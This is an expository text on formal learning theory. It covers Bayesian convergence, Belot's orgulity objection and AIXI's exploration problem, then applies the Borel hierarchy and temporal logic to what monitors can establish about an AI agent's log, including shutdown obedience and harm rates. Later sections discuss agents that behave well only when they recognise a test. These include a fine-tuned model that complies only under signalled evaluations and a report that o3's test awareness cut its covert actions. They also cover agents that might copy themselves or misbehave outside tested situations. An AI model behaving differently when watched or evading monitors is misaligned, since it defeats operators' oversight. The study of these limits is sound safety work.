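The guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor is a special case of the Bayesian convergence theorem, which *Deceptive Credences* (2020) traces to Joseph Doob. Under this theorem, an agent's belief in any Borel hypothesis converges to the truth except on a set of streams to which her prior gives probability zero. The theorem covers hypotheses at every level of the Borel hierarchy, including those about limiting frequencies and islands of swans that no learner can decide in the limit.

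The reconciliation lies in the exceptions. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a fair coin will produce all the digits or that the coin will at some point disappear. In the second case there is a one-half chance before each digit that the coin disappears, after which all digits are 0. Let F be the hypothesis that only finitely many digits are 1. If the last 1 so far was digit m and she has seen n digits, Bayes's theorem gives odds on F of

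(2/3)·2ⁿ⁻²ᵐ + (1/3)·2⁻ⁿ to 1.

Now let the 1s come at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

| Digits seen | Her probability for F |
|---|---|
| 9 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 99 | short of 100% by less than 10⁻²³ |
| 100 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |

Long runs of 0s make her nearly certain that the 1s have stopped, and each new 1 reverses this, so her belief swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever. A very short program prints this stream, but her prior gives the stream probability zero. Her belief tends to 1 on exactly the streams with finitely many 1s, so she verifies F gradually without exception, but she cannot decide it.

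Suppose she plans to look at 30 digits and say "finitely many" if the last 20 are all 0. Before she sees any digits, her prior gives this rule a better than 99.97% chance of being right about the infinite stream.

A universal predictor, adjusted in the standard way to be a proper probability, does better on this stream. It gives every computable stream positive probability, so its belief in any hypothesis converges to the truth on each such stream. It still fails on some uncomputable streams. Whatever the data so far, a long enough run of 0s raises its belief in F above 90%, and a long enough run of 1s lowers it below 10%. A demon can therefore alternate such runs forever, producing an uncomputable stream on which the belief never converges.

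### How large the failures are

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the convergence theorem is a liability for Bayesianism because it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". His example is the question of whether a stream is the binary expansion of a rational number. He shows that every Bayesian agent fails to converge to the truth on a rich infinite family of streams.

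Suppose that, whatever an agent has seen so far, her belief in F can still rise above 90% and can still fall below 10%. For each n, consider the set of streams on which her belief rises above 90% at some stage after n. This set is open, because finitely many digits are enough to establish that the rise has happened. It is also dense, because every finite sequence has a continuation in it. The same holds for falling below 10%. On any stream that lies in all of these sets, her belief oscillates forever. Since there are countably many of these sets, and each is open and dense, their intersection is topologically large and its complement is meagre. She therefore converges only on a meagre set, even though she is certain that she will converge.

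When all streams are possible, Belot's problem cannot arise for a question that a learner can decide in the limit. Such a hypothesis H is Δ2, so both H and its negation are countable unions of closed sets. By Baire's theorem, every finite sequence then has a finite continuation that settles H with certainty. An agent who gives every finite sequence positive probability is right from that point on, so she converges on an open dense set of streams. She may still fail on streams outside that set. If she gives "all ravens are black" probability zero, she fails on the stream BBBB…, and this failure counts under Kelly's standard even though a single stream is topologically negligible.

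Kelly raised a similar worry in 1996, but *Pride and Probability* notes that his version counts streams and does not use topology. A set of probability zero can have as many members as the set of all streams. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, extends the criticism to the prediction of binary streams, where any given method fails on far more streams, in one sense or another, than it succeeds on.

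### Replies on behalf of probability one

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, reviewing Kelly's book (1998), replied that most statisticians regard a result with probability one as about as close to certainty as the real world allows. He also thought Kelly had offered no interesting scientific example in which the exceptions matter, and doubted that there are any.

This reply is strong when the probability describes the process that produces the data. The test for a coin's bias converges with probability one whatever the bias is, so it fails only on a set of sequences with probability zero. In the Bayesian theorem the probability is the agent's own opinion, and the true stream may be certain to fall in a set to which she gives probability zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes an agent who is sure that a coin's bias is either 0.6 or 0.4, and finds the two equally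 likely, when the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies her odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. With probability one, this surplus takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, and she becomes more than 99% sure of 0.6 infinitely often and of 0.4 infinitely often. Mistaken assumptions of this kind are common in science, so the exceptions matter in practice.

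Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks Belot's worry can be largely defused by reading the theorem as a statement about a large but finite number of observations. For any hypothesis and any margin, an agent's prior makes it very probable that after enough observations her belief will be within that margin of the truth. The 30-digit rule is an example. This reading does not require comparing the sizes of sets of infinite streams. The objection about the coin remains, however, because the high probability is still the agent's own.

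Algorithmic randomness helps explain the exceptions. A stream is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it obeys every statistical law that the prior implies and a program can test. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) shows that, for suitably computable priors and quantities, the streams on which beliefs converge are exactly those that are random under standard definitions. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) proves that if two computable priors are close enough to begin with, their predictions come together on every algorithmically random stream.

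The agent who expects a fair coin or a disappearing one believes that either the 1s stop or their share tends to one half. The stream with 1s at powers of ten breaks this law, and a program could notice the violation. So a Bayesian who fails in this way could in principle see that the data do not look as she expected. She can use the theory to work out what her prior rules out, but not to decide which prior to have.

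Another reply gives up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose an ornithologist gives "all ravens are black" probability one half and, if it is false, considers every position for the first white raven equally likely. Each position must then get probability zero, which violates countable additivity. After any finite number of black ravens, she still gives the generalisation probability one half, because she was already certain that any white raven would come later.

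Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, since they may doubt that they will converge. If the ornithologist accepts countable additivity, she must be able to name a number of observations such that she is 99% sure a white raven will have appeared by then, if there is one.

*Deceptive Credences* objects that priors of the kind Elga recommends are deceptive rather than modest. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart think that some critics of Belot have misread him. They draw an analogy with the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who argued against making countable additivity compulsory. The analogy suggests a moderate version of Belot's complaint, in which an agent may be certain that she will find the truth, but a theory of rationality should not require her to be. Researchers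 are still studying how much additivity is needed for convergence. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) rules out one candidate for the exact condition.

### A reliable prior for every solvable question

Some priors succeed on every possible stream. Earman conjectured that every problem with a reliable method also has a reliable Bayesian method. Juhl proved this only for problems with two possible observations, but when the learner must find the true hypothesis in a countable list, a direct construction works for any countable number of possible observations.

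If some learner can identify the true hypothesis, the hypotheses break up into a single list of refutable claims E1, E2, E3, …. For each finite sequence σ that can occur, we choose one stream that begins with σ and makes true the first claim that σ does not refute. The prior gives positive weight only to the chosen streams. The weights fall so steeply that the longer sequences that begin with σ together have only a small share of the weight of σ, and this share tends to zero as σ gets longer.

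Let x be the actual stream and Ek the first claim on the list that is true of x. We can sort the chosen streams that still agree with the data.

- Once the data have refuted the claims before Ek, the stream chosen for the current data makes Ek true, so it belongs to the right hypothesis.
- Only finitely many streams were chosen before that stage. Those that belong to a wrong hypothesis differ from x, so the data eventually rule them out.
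- The streams chosen for longer sequences may belong to wrong hypotheses, but their combined weight becomes negligible.

The agent's belief in the right hypothesis therefore tends to 1 on every possible stream, even if x itself has prior probability zero.

The construction builds the reliable method's list of refutable claims into the prior. An ideal agent who updates by Bayes' rule can therefore still answer any answerable question if she has a suitable prior, but updating does not help her find that prior. The prior may be uncomputable, which fits the finding that requiring consistency can make computable agents fail.

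### When the predictor has to act

Everything so far concerns an observer whose predictions do not affect the data. An agent such as AIXI chooses actions, and what it sees depends on them. Suppose that each day a worker can either take a safe job, which pays 0.5, or prospect for gold, which pays nothing that day. In one possible world, prospecting never pays off. In another, one day of prospecting on or after day T opens a mine that pays 1 every day from then on. Each day's pay counts 1% less than the previous day's.

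If the worker's prior makes a mine unlikely enough, she takes the safe job every day. She predicts a payment of 0.5 and is always right. Yet if there is a mine, she earns about half of what she could. Solomonoff's bound covers only the observations that her own actions produce, and she never makes the observation that would show her mistake. AIXI has the same defect. Leike and Hutter describe its exploration as insufficient to overcome the bias of its prior.

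Tor Lattimore and Hutter asked in 2011 whether another agent could do better. They called an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its future rewards tends to the best possible value. They proved that no deterministic agent achieves this.

The worker example shows why. In the world without a mine, the value of her future on any day she prospects is at most 0.495, when she could have had 0.5. To be strongly optimal there, she must eventually stop prospecting. Let T be a day after she last prospects. In the world where the mine opens from day T, she sees the same data, so she never prospects again and stays at 0.5 when she could have had 0.99.

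Lattimore and Hutter also defined a weak version, in which the shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. The worker can meet it by prospecting on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. If there is a mine, she will find it, and if there is none, the lost days become too rare to affect the average. Lattimore and Hutter showed that, for some ways of discounting future rewards, some agent is weakly optimal in every computable environment, but no such agent is computable.

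Lattimore later designed BayesExp, which adds phases to AIXI in which the agent ignores reward and explores to gain information. BayesExp is weakly optimal even in random environments, but it relies on exactly optimal strategies, which are in general not limit computable. Leike and Hutter used approximately optimal strategies instead and obtained a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer can then approximate it ever more closely.

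## Questions about whether an AI agent is safe

People who run an AI agent face an inductive problem when they try to judge from its behavior whether it is safe. Suppose an operator runs an agent forever and keeps a log. Each entry records one action and any request to shut down, and marks whether the action was forbidden, mistaken or harmful. The log is then a data stream, and many claims about the agent's safety are sets of streams. We assume the marks are correct, although in practice it may be very hard to judge whether an action was harmful.

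### Four claims about an endless log

We can grade four claims by counting quantifiers.

- "The agent never takes a forbidden action." For all n, entry n records no forbidden action, so the claim is Π1.
- "The agent eventually obeys every shutdown request." For all n there is an m ≥ n such that, if entry n contains a request, entry m records a shutdown. This is Π2. (The log continues after a shutdown, and one shutdown answers all earlier requests.)
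- "The agent errs only finitely often." There is an m such that for all n > m, entry n records no error. This is Σ2.
- "The long-run rate of harm is at most r." For every k there is an m such that for all n ≥ m, the share of harmful actions among the first n is at most r + 1/k. This is Π3.

If every log is possible, none of these grades can be lowered. The first claim is the raven generalisation, and the third is the swan hypothesis with errors as black swans. For the second, we turn a stream of swans into a log by writing a shutdown for each black swan and a request for each white one. The agent obeys every request if and only if infinitely many swans are black. For the fourth, we reuse the translation of island swans into coin tosses. It moves the share of heads away from one half only by raising it, so if heads count as harm, it proves that "the rate is at most one half" is Π3-complete.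 Small changes give the same result for every other r below 1.

A monitor is a program that reads the log and returns a verdict after each entry. Kelly's theorem fixes what it can promise.

| Claim | Grade | What a monitor can promise | A stricter claim that a monitor can refute with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | Π1 | An alarm at the first forbidden action, and no false alarms | The claim itself |
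| Every shutdown request eventually obeyed | Π2 | Verdicts that settle on "false" exactly if the claim is false | Every request obeyed within ten entries |
| Finitely many errors | Σ2 | Verdicts that settle on "true" exactly if the claim is true | At most ten errors in all |
| Rate of harm at most 0.5% | Π3 | A degree of confidence that tends to 1 exactly if the claim is true | At most five harms in any 1,000 consecutive actions |

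For shutdown requests, the monitor returns "false" while a request is waiting and "true" otherwise. For errors, it uses the rule for swans with finitely many exceptions. For the rate of harm, it returns 1 minus the amount by which the current share exceeds r.

No finite log proves or refutes any of the last three claims. An agent that has ignored a request for a year may still obey it tomorrow, and one that has made a million errors may never make another. The stricter claims avoid this problem. An agent that meets a row's stricter claim also meets the original one, so an operator can often avoid a high grade by using the stricter claim instead. But she will sometimes reject an agent that meets her original requirement, such as one that takes eleven entries to shut down.

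"There is some deadline that the agent always meets" is stronger than "the agent eventually obeys every request", because a single deadline must hold for every request, but it is weaker than the ten-entry rule. The deadline claim is Σ2, so a monitor can verify it in the limit by returning "false" whenever the longest delay so far increases and "true" otherwise. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) shows that a monitor can track the longest delay with two counters if only one request is pending at a time.

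Their closest example to a rate of harm is a server's average response time, which they define as the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. If the running average swings forever between one second and one minute, this definition gives one second. For harm, an operator would want the highest such level. The claim "the rate of harm keeps returning to r or below, within any margin" is only Π2, but an agent can satisfy it while causing harm at a rate far above r for longer and longer periods.

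### The same classes in temporal logic

Computer scientists who check software reached these classes independently. An operating system is supposed to run indefinitely, so a requirement on it is a set of infinite sequences of states. In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided such requirements into safety properties ("something bad never happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) divides them more finely by how often the good thing happens.

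| Class | The good thing happens | Borel grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | always | Π1 |
| Guarantee | at least once | Σ1 |
| Recurrence | infinitely often | Π2 |
| Persistence | always, from some point on | Σ2 |

Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". "Always" means "for all moments" and "eventually" means "there is a moment", so "always eventually" expresses recurrence and "eventually always" expresses persistence. *The Safety-Progress Classification* (Chang, Manna and Pnueli, 1993) gave the scheme its current name.

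Manna and Pnueli wanted the classes to serve as a checklist for people who write requirements. Suppose two programs must never use the same resource at once, and the designer forgets to require that each eventually gets its turn. A system that never lets either program use the resource then meets the stated requirement. Similarly, an agent that does nothing never takes a forbidden action, so an operator who wants a useful agent also needs claims from the higher classes.

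An "obligation" is a finite Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, such as "the agent never opens the customer database, or at some point it files a report". A monitor can decide this example with at most two changes of verdict, from "true" to "false" when the agent opens the database and back to "true" when it files the report. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property is a conjunction of k such either-or claims if and only if a monitor can decide it with at most 2k changes. Their proof assumes that the monitor starts with "true", and the result can fail without this assumption. For example, a crew that starts with "false" needs at most two changes to decide whether there are between one and three other intelligent life forms, but no single either-or claim expresses this hypothesis.

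Obligations are therefore the finite levels of the difference hierarchy. Manna and Pnueli state that they are also exactly the properties in both the recurrence and the persistence class. This is true of properties that a finite-state machine can recognise, but not in general. Suppose the log opens with an arbitrary number n, and the claim is that the agent makes an even number of errors, counting only the first n. A monitor can decide this claim in the limit, so it is Δ2, but no fixed number of changes of verdict is enough for every n.

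The last class, "reactivity", consists of the finite Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. Every formula of temporal logic expresses a property in this class, so none can express a limit on the long-run rate of harm, because that property is Π3-complete.

In practice, most requirements have low grades. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a standard collection of 55 specification patterns in 1998. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, classifies 37 of them as safety properties, 12 as recurrence, two as obligation, two as reactivity, one as guarantee and one as persistence. For two thirds of the patterns, a monitor can therefore detect any violation with certainty.

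### Final verdicts

Much of the research on monitoring allows only verdicts that the monitor never takes back. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a finite record definitive for a property if every continuation of it has the property. Neither the claim "every request is eventually acknowledged" nor its negation has a definitive record, because after any finite log, endless unanswered requests would make the claim false and endless acknowledgements would make it true. They conclude that no monitor can be useful for this claim.

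That is too strong, because the monitor in the table refutes in the limit the corresponding claim about shutdown requests. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a monitor can do this for every recurrence property. A light that stays red while a request is waiting is useful to the operator, even though it never gives a final verdict.

Researchers disagree about which properties to call monitorable. Under the weak definition, which many attribute to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, a property is monitorable if some finite record settles whether it holds. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart require that every finite record have a continuation that settles it. The claim "the agent's second action is a login, or it makes backups infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, because a login as the second action proves it. But if the second action is something else, nothing that happens later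 can settle the question, so the claim fails the stricter definition.

Combining weakly monitorable claims can also produce a claim that is not weakly monitorable. "The second action is not a login, or the agent makes backups infinitely often" is weakly monitorable too, but the conjunction of the two claims is "the agent makes backups infinitely often", which no finite record can settle. Amjad and colleagues prove that claims meeting the stronger definition still meet it when negated or combined finitely many times, and they checked all their proofs with a computer proof assistant.

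*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum in which weaker guarantees from the monitor make more properties monitorable. Kelly's table of standards has the same structure. In temporal logic, the formulas that are monitorable by the stronger definition include all safety and guarantee properties and some but not all others (*Runtime Verification*, 2026).

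Even the stronger definition of monitorability does not match the Borel grades. The claim "the agent sounds an alarm at some point, or it eventually obeys every shutdown request" is monitorable, because the next entry in the log could always be an alarm, which would prove the claim. But on logs without an alarm it is equivalent to the claim about shutdown requests, so it is Π2-complete, and no monitor can decide it in the limit. Conversely, if every log is possible, any claim that a monitor can decide in the limit is monitorable in this sense, by the Baire argument used for Belot's objection.

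The definition requires only that a deciding event could still happen. In topological terms, the logs on which no finite part settles the claim must not fill a whole fan, which is the set of all logs that extend a given finite log. The actual log can still be one of these unsettled logs, so the deciding event may never happen.

Logicians have also graded the complexity of monitorability itself, as Beros did for learnability. *The complexity of being monitorable* (2026) shows that, for countable spaces, the complexity of the family of all monitorable sets can differ greatly depending on whether countably many basic observations generate the topology.

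### What assumptions buy

Background assumptions can lower all four grades at once. Suppose the agent and everything that affects it, including the person who sends the shutdown requests, form a closed deterministic system with n possible states, each of which determines the current action and the next state. Two of the first n + 1 states must be the same, and from the first repetition on, the system repeats the same loop forever. So if the agent ever takes a forbidden action, it first does so within n steps.

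An operator who can see the agent's states can answer all four questions as soon as a state recurs. For example, the agent errs only finitely often if and only if the loop contains no error, and its long-run rate of harm is the share of harmful actions in the loop. All four claims are now decidable by a deadline fixed in advance.

The deadline grows exponentially with the system's memory. With 20 bits there are about a million states, which a computer can step through in moments. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The wait can be that long, because a 100-bit counter that takes a forbidden action only when all its digits are 1 behaves perfectly for 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps. Until then, its log is identical to that of a counter that never misbehaves.

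An agent that talks to users is not a closed system, because its next state depends on what they type. If a tester can restart an agent with n states and choose its inputs, fewer than n inputs are enough to make it take any forbidden action it can take, but she does not know which inputs. With 30 states and two possible inputs at each step, there are more than 500 million sequences of 29 inputs.

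Restarting an agent also lets us verify claims that no single run could establish. *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification* (2026) studies monitors that can watch several runs of a system, so each observation is a finite set of finite records. With two runs, for example, a monitor can verify that an agent sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same first request.

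The operator could instead assume that every action has the same independent chance of causing harm. The claim that this chance is at most r is then statistically refutable, like the claim that a coin's bias is at most one half. If 3,000 actions in a row are harmless, she can reject the hypothesis that the chance is 0.1% or more, because at 0.1% such a run would occur only about 5% of the time. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which fails for an agent that changes as it learns or that behaves well until it gains access to something valuable.

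### Grades without deadlines

A common-sense objection to grading these claims is that the grade gives no rates or deadlines, which an operator needs. "The agent never takes a forbidden action" has the lowest grade of the four, but the monitor's alarm comes only after the action, which is too late if the action can't be undone, such as leaking a secret. The 100-bit counter has an even lower grade, yet testing it is infeasible. However, an operator who cares only about the next million actions has a question with a deadline, whatever the grade of the claim about the endless log.

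As the objection says, a low grade does not guarantee that a hypothesis can be tested in practice. But a high grade does rule out some claims about testing. Suppose a vendor says that after 10,000 log entries a monitor will be able to decide whether the agent eventually obeys every shutdown request. If every log were possible, the hypothesis that it does would have to be Δ1, and it is not. The vendor must therefore be assuming something about the agent, and the operator can ask what the assumption is and whether there is any evidence for it.

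### Questions that no log can settle

The operator could answer all four questions if she could read the whole infinite log. Some other questions would remain open even then, because different answers fit the same data stream. Learning theorists call this global underdetermination. A globally underdetermined hypothesis does not correspond to a set of data streams, so it has no grade, and no learner can settle it in any of Kelly's senses.

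Many questions about what an agent would do are like this. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the agent would copy itself to another computer if it found the password. If the agent never finds the password, its log is the same whether the answer is yes or no.

Experiments can remove this problem if a tester can put the agent into any situation on an infinite list, restart it each time, and rely on it to respond the same way whenever the situation is the same. Then "the agent takes a forbidden action in some situation on the list" is verifiable, because she can work through the list. But this works only if the agent behaves in a test as it would in the real situation.

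*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that can recognise when they are being tested. An evaluation yields a finite set of interactions, and two hypotheses about the agent are equivalent under that evaluation if they give every possible result the same probability. An agent that always complies and one that complies only when it recognises a test can be equivalent, so a perfect score shows only that the agent complies when tested. To show that an agent of the second kind is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

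The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and how much it matters in practice depends on how well agents recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro counts an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with being tested, however weakly. But many tests are likely to expose an agent that relies on a weak signal. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it takes itself to be in real use, and mistakes 1% of tests for real use. Its chance of getting through 500 independent tests without misbehaving is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To remain undetected, the agent must misbehave only on signs that no test contains. Catching it therefore depends on whether testers can reproduce every such sign, and they cannot know in advance what all of them are.

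Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is. There is also evidence from models that nobody trained to recognise tests. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that a method for training models not to take covert actions had reduced the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

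Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification needs more than inputs and outputs. An operator who has the agent's program has more, because the program determines what the agent would do in every situation. The question is then no longer underdetermined, but it becomes a mathematical one. Among programs that always give an answer, the property of never responding to any input with a forbidden action is Π1-complete, so no general method can decide which programs have it. A language model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, but if it can receive any of 100,000 word pieces at each of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

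### Rewards that fit the same conduct

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal what it wants. The usual way to infer this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes how someone acts and looks for the reward function that person is trying to maximise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider people who may not be good at getting what they want. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a way of acting. Only the resulting behaviour can be observed.

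Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee every day. She may prefer tea and plan well, prefer coffee and systematically choose whatever she likes least, or have no preference and choose tea out of habit. All three accounts predict the same choice on every future day. For any conduct and any reward function, some planner would produce that conduct given that reward function, such as one that ignores rewards and always produces it. So whatever policy an assistant follows in trying to serve this person, some reward function that fits her conduct makes the assistant's loss at least half the greatest loss any policy could incur.

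A preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program also determines the agent's behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior alone. The habit account comes close to this minimum because it consists of only the behavior and a reward of zero. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in a sensible account also leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. These arguments are semi-formal because nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable programming language.

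We can infer the person's rewards from her behavior if we know how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing that observing her in enough different environments is sufficient if she always acts optimally. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that if she chooses with a known kind of randomness, observing her in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that inference requires some assumption about planning, which observation alone cannot supply.

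The problem matters more for an assistant that must learn what people want than for an operator who judges an agent's safety. An operator who knew what the agent would do in every situation would not need its reward function. She needs it only to predict what the agent will do in situations she has not tested, and reward functions that fit the tests equally well may give different predictions.

### Uses in alignment theory

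AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, already use parts of this theory. They use the grades mostly as vocabulary, to distinguish claims that an observation can prove from claims that it can only disprove. The theorems about monitors are proven, but applying them to an AI agent's log is a proposal, and it depends on the marks in the log being correct and the agent continuing to run.

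Researchers have asked whether an ordinary computer could test the claim that a box does something no computer can do. One example is what alignment researchers call an arbitration oracle. It takes any program that prints 0 or 1 if it halts, and returns 0 or 1. If the program halts, the oracle must return the digit the program prints. Otherwise, it can return either digit. A computer can refute the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle by running programs until one halts and prints a different digit from the one the box returned. But no computer could be an arbitration oracle, because we could then write a program that computes the oracle's answer about that same program and prints the opposite digit.

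This is consistent with Kelly and Schulte's result that a refutable theory with binary data has computable predictions if it is true on only one stream. The theory that a box is an arbitration oracle is true on many streams, because the box can give any answer about programs that never halt.

Such tests can establish that a box is as powerful as an arbitration oracle, but not that it is more powerful. If a theory about a binary stream is true of at least one stream, and a program can refute it with certainty whenever it is false, then someone with an arbitration oracle can produce a stream that satisfies it, digit by digit. At each step she asks the oracle about a program that tries in parallel to refute all streams that continue with 0 and all streams that continue with 1. The program prints 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 if the second does. She adds the oracle's answer to the stream,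 and the result can always be continued to a stream that satisfies the theory. A box with no more power than hers can therefore pass every test of the theory.

Another line of work concerns uncertainty about mathematics. The logical inductor, one reply to Kelly and Schulte's argument against consistency, works like a market in which traders buy and sell tickets on mathematical sentences. A ticket pays a dollar once someone proves its sentence. A program sets the prices so that no trader from a large class can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited sum. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that this market ignores quantifiers, so the price of "some number has property P" need not be related to the prices of claims about particular numbers. The market also depends on the axioms used in the proofs.

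Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh look for bets that work at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A ticket on a verifiable claim can pay a dollar when the claim is verified. A ticket on a refutable claim can pay a dollar at once, which the holder must return if the claim is refuted. For higher levels, the price of a ticket could follow the evidence, tending to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. They prove that no computable rule can set such prices once the claims include all those at level Σ4 or Π4. Kelly's table shows that the rule already fails at level Σ2, because such prices would decide every claim gradually.

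Their alternative is a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. For each "there is" in the claim, the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, at least one of which should make the rest of the claim true. At each "for all", the Falsifier names a finite set, and the rest must hold for every number in it. When no quantifiers remain, the players check the facts. If the claim is that the agent eventually obeys every shutdown request, the Falsifier picks some requests and the Verifier must name times by which the agent will have obeyed them.

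The price of a ticket is what people will pay to play the Verifier. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge, this price is not the usual probability that the claim is true. A trader who is sure that the agent will obey every request, but has no idea when, would pay little for the ticket. The price therefore depends on whether traders know a deadline, which the grade of the claim does not provide.

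The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda addresses rates more directly. The goal is to find regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy it could have followed. Because some mistakes are irreversible, no learner can have such a bound in every environment. Kosoy has therefore studied agents that can defer to an adviser who knows which actions are safe.
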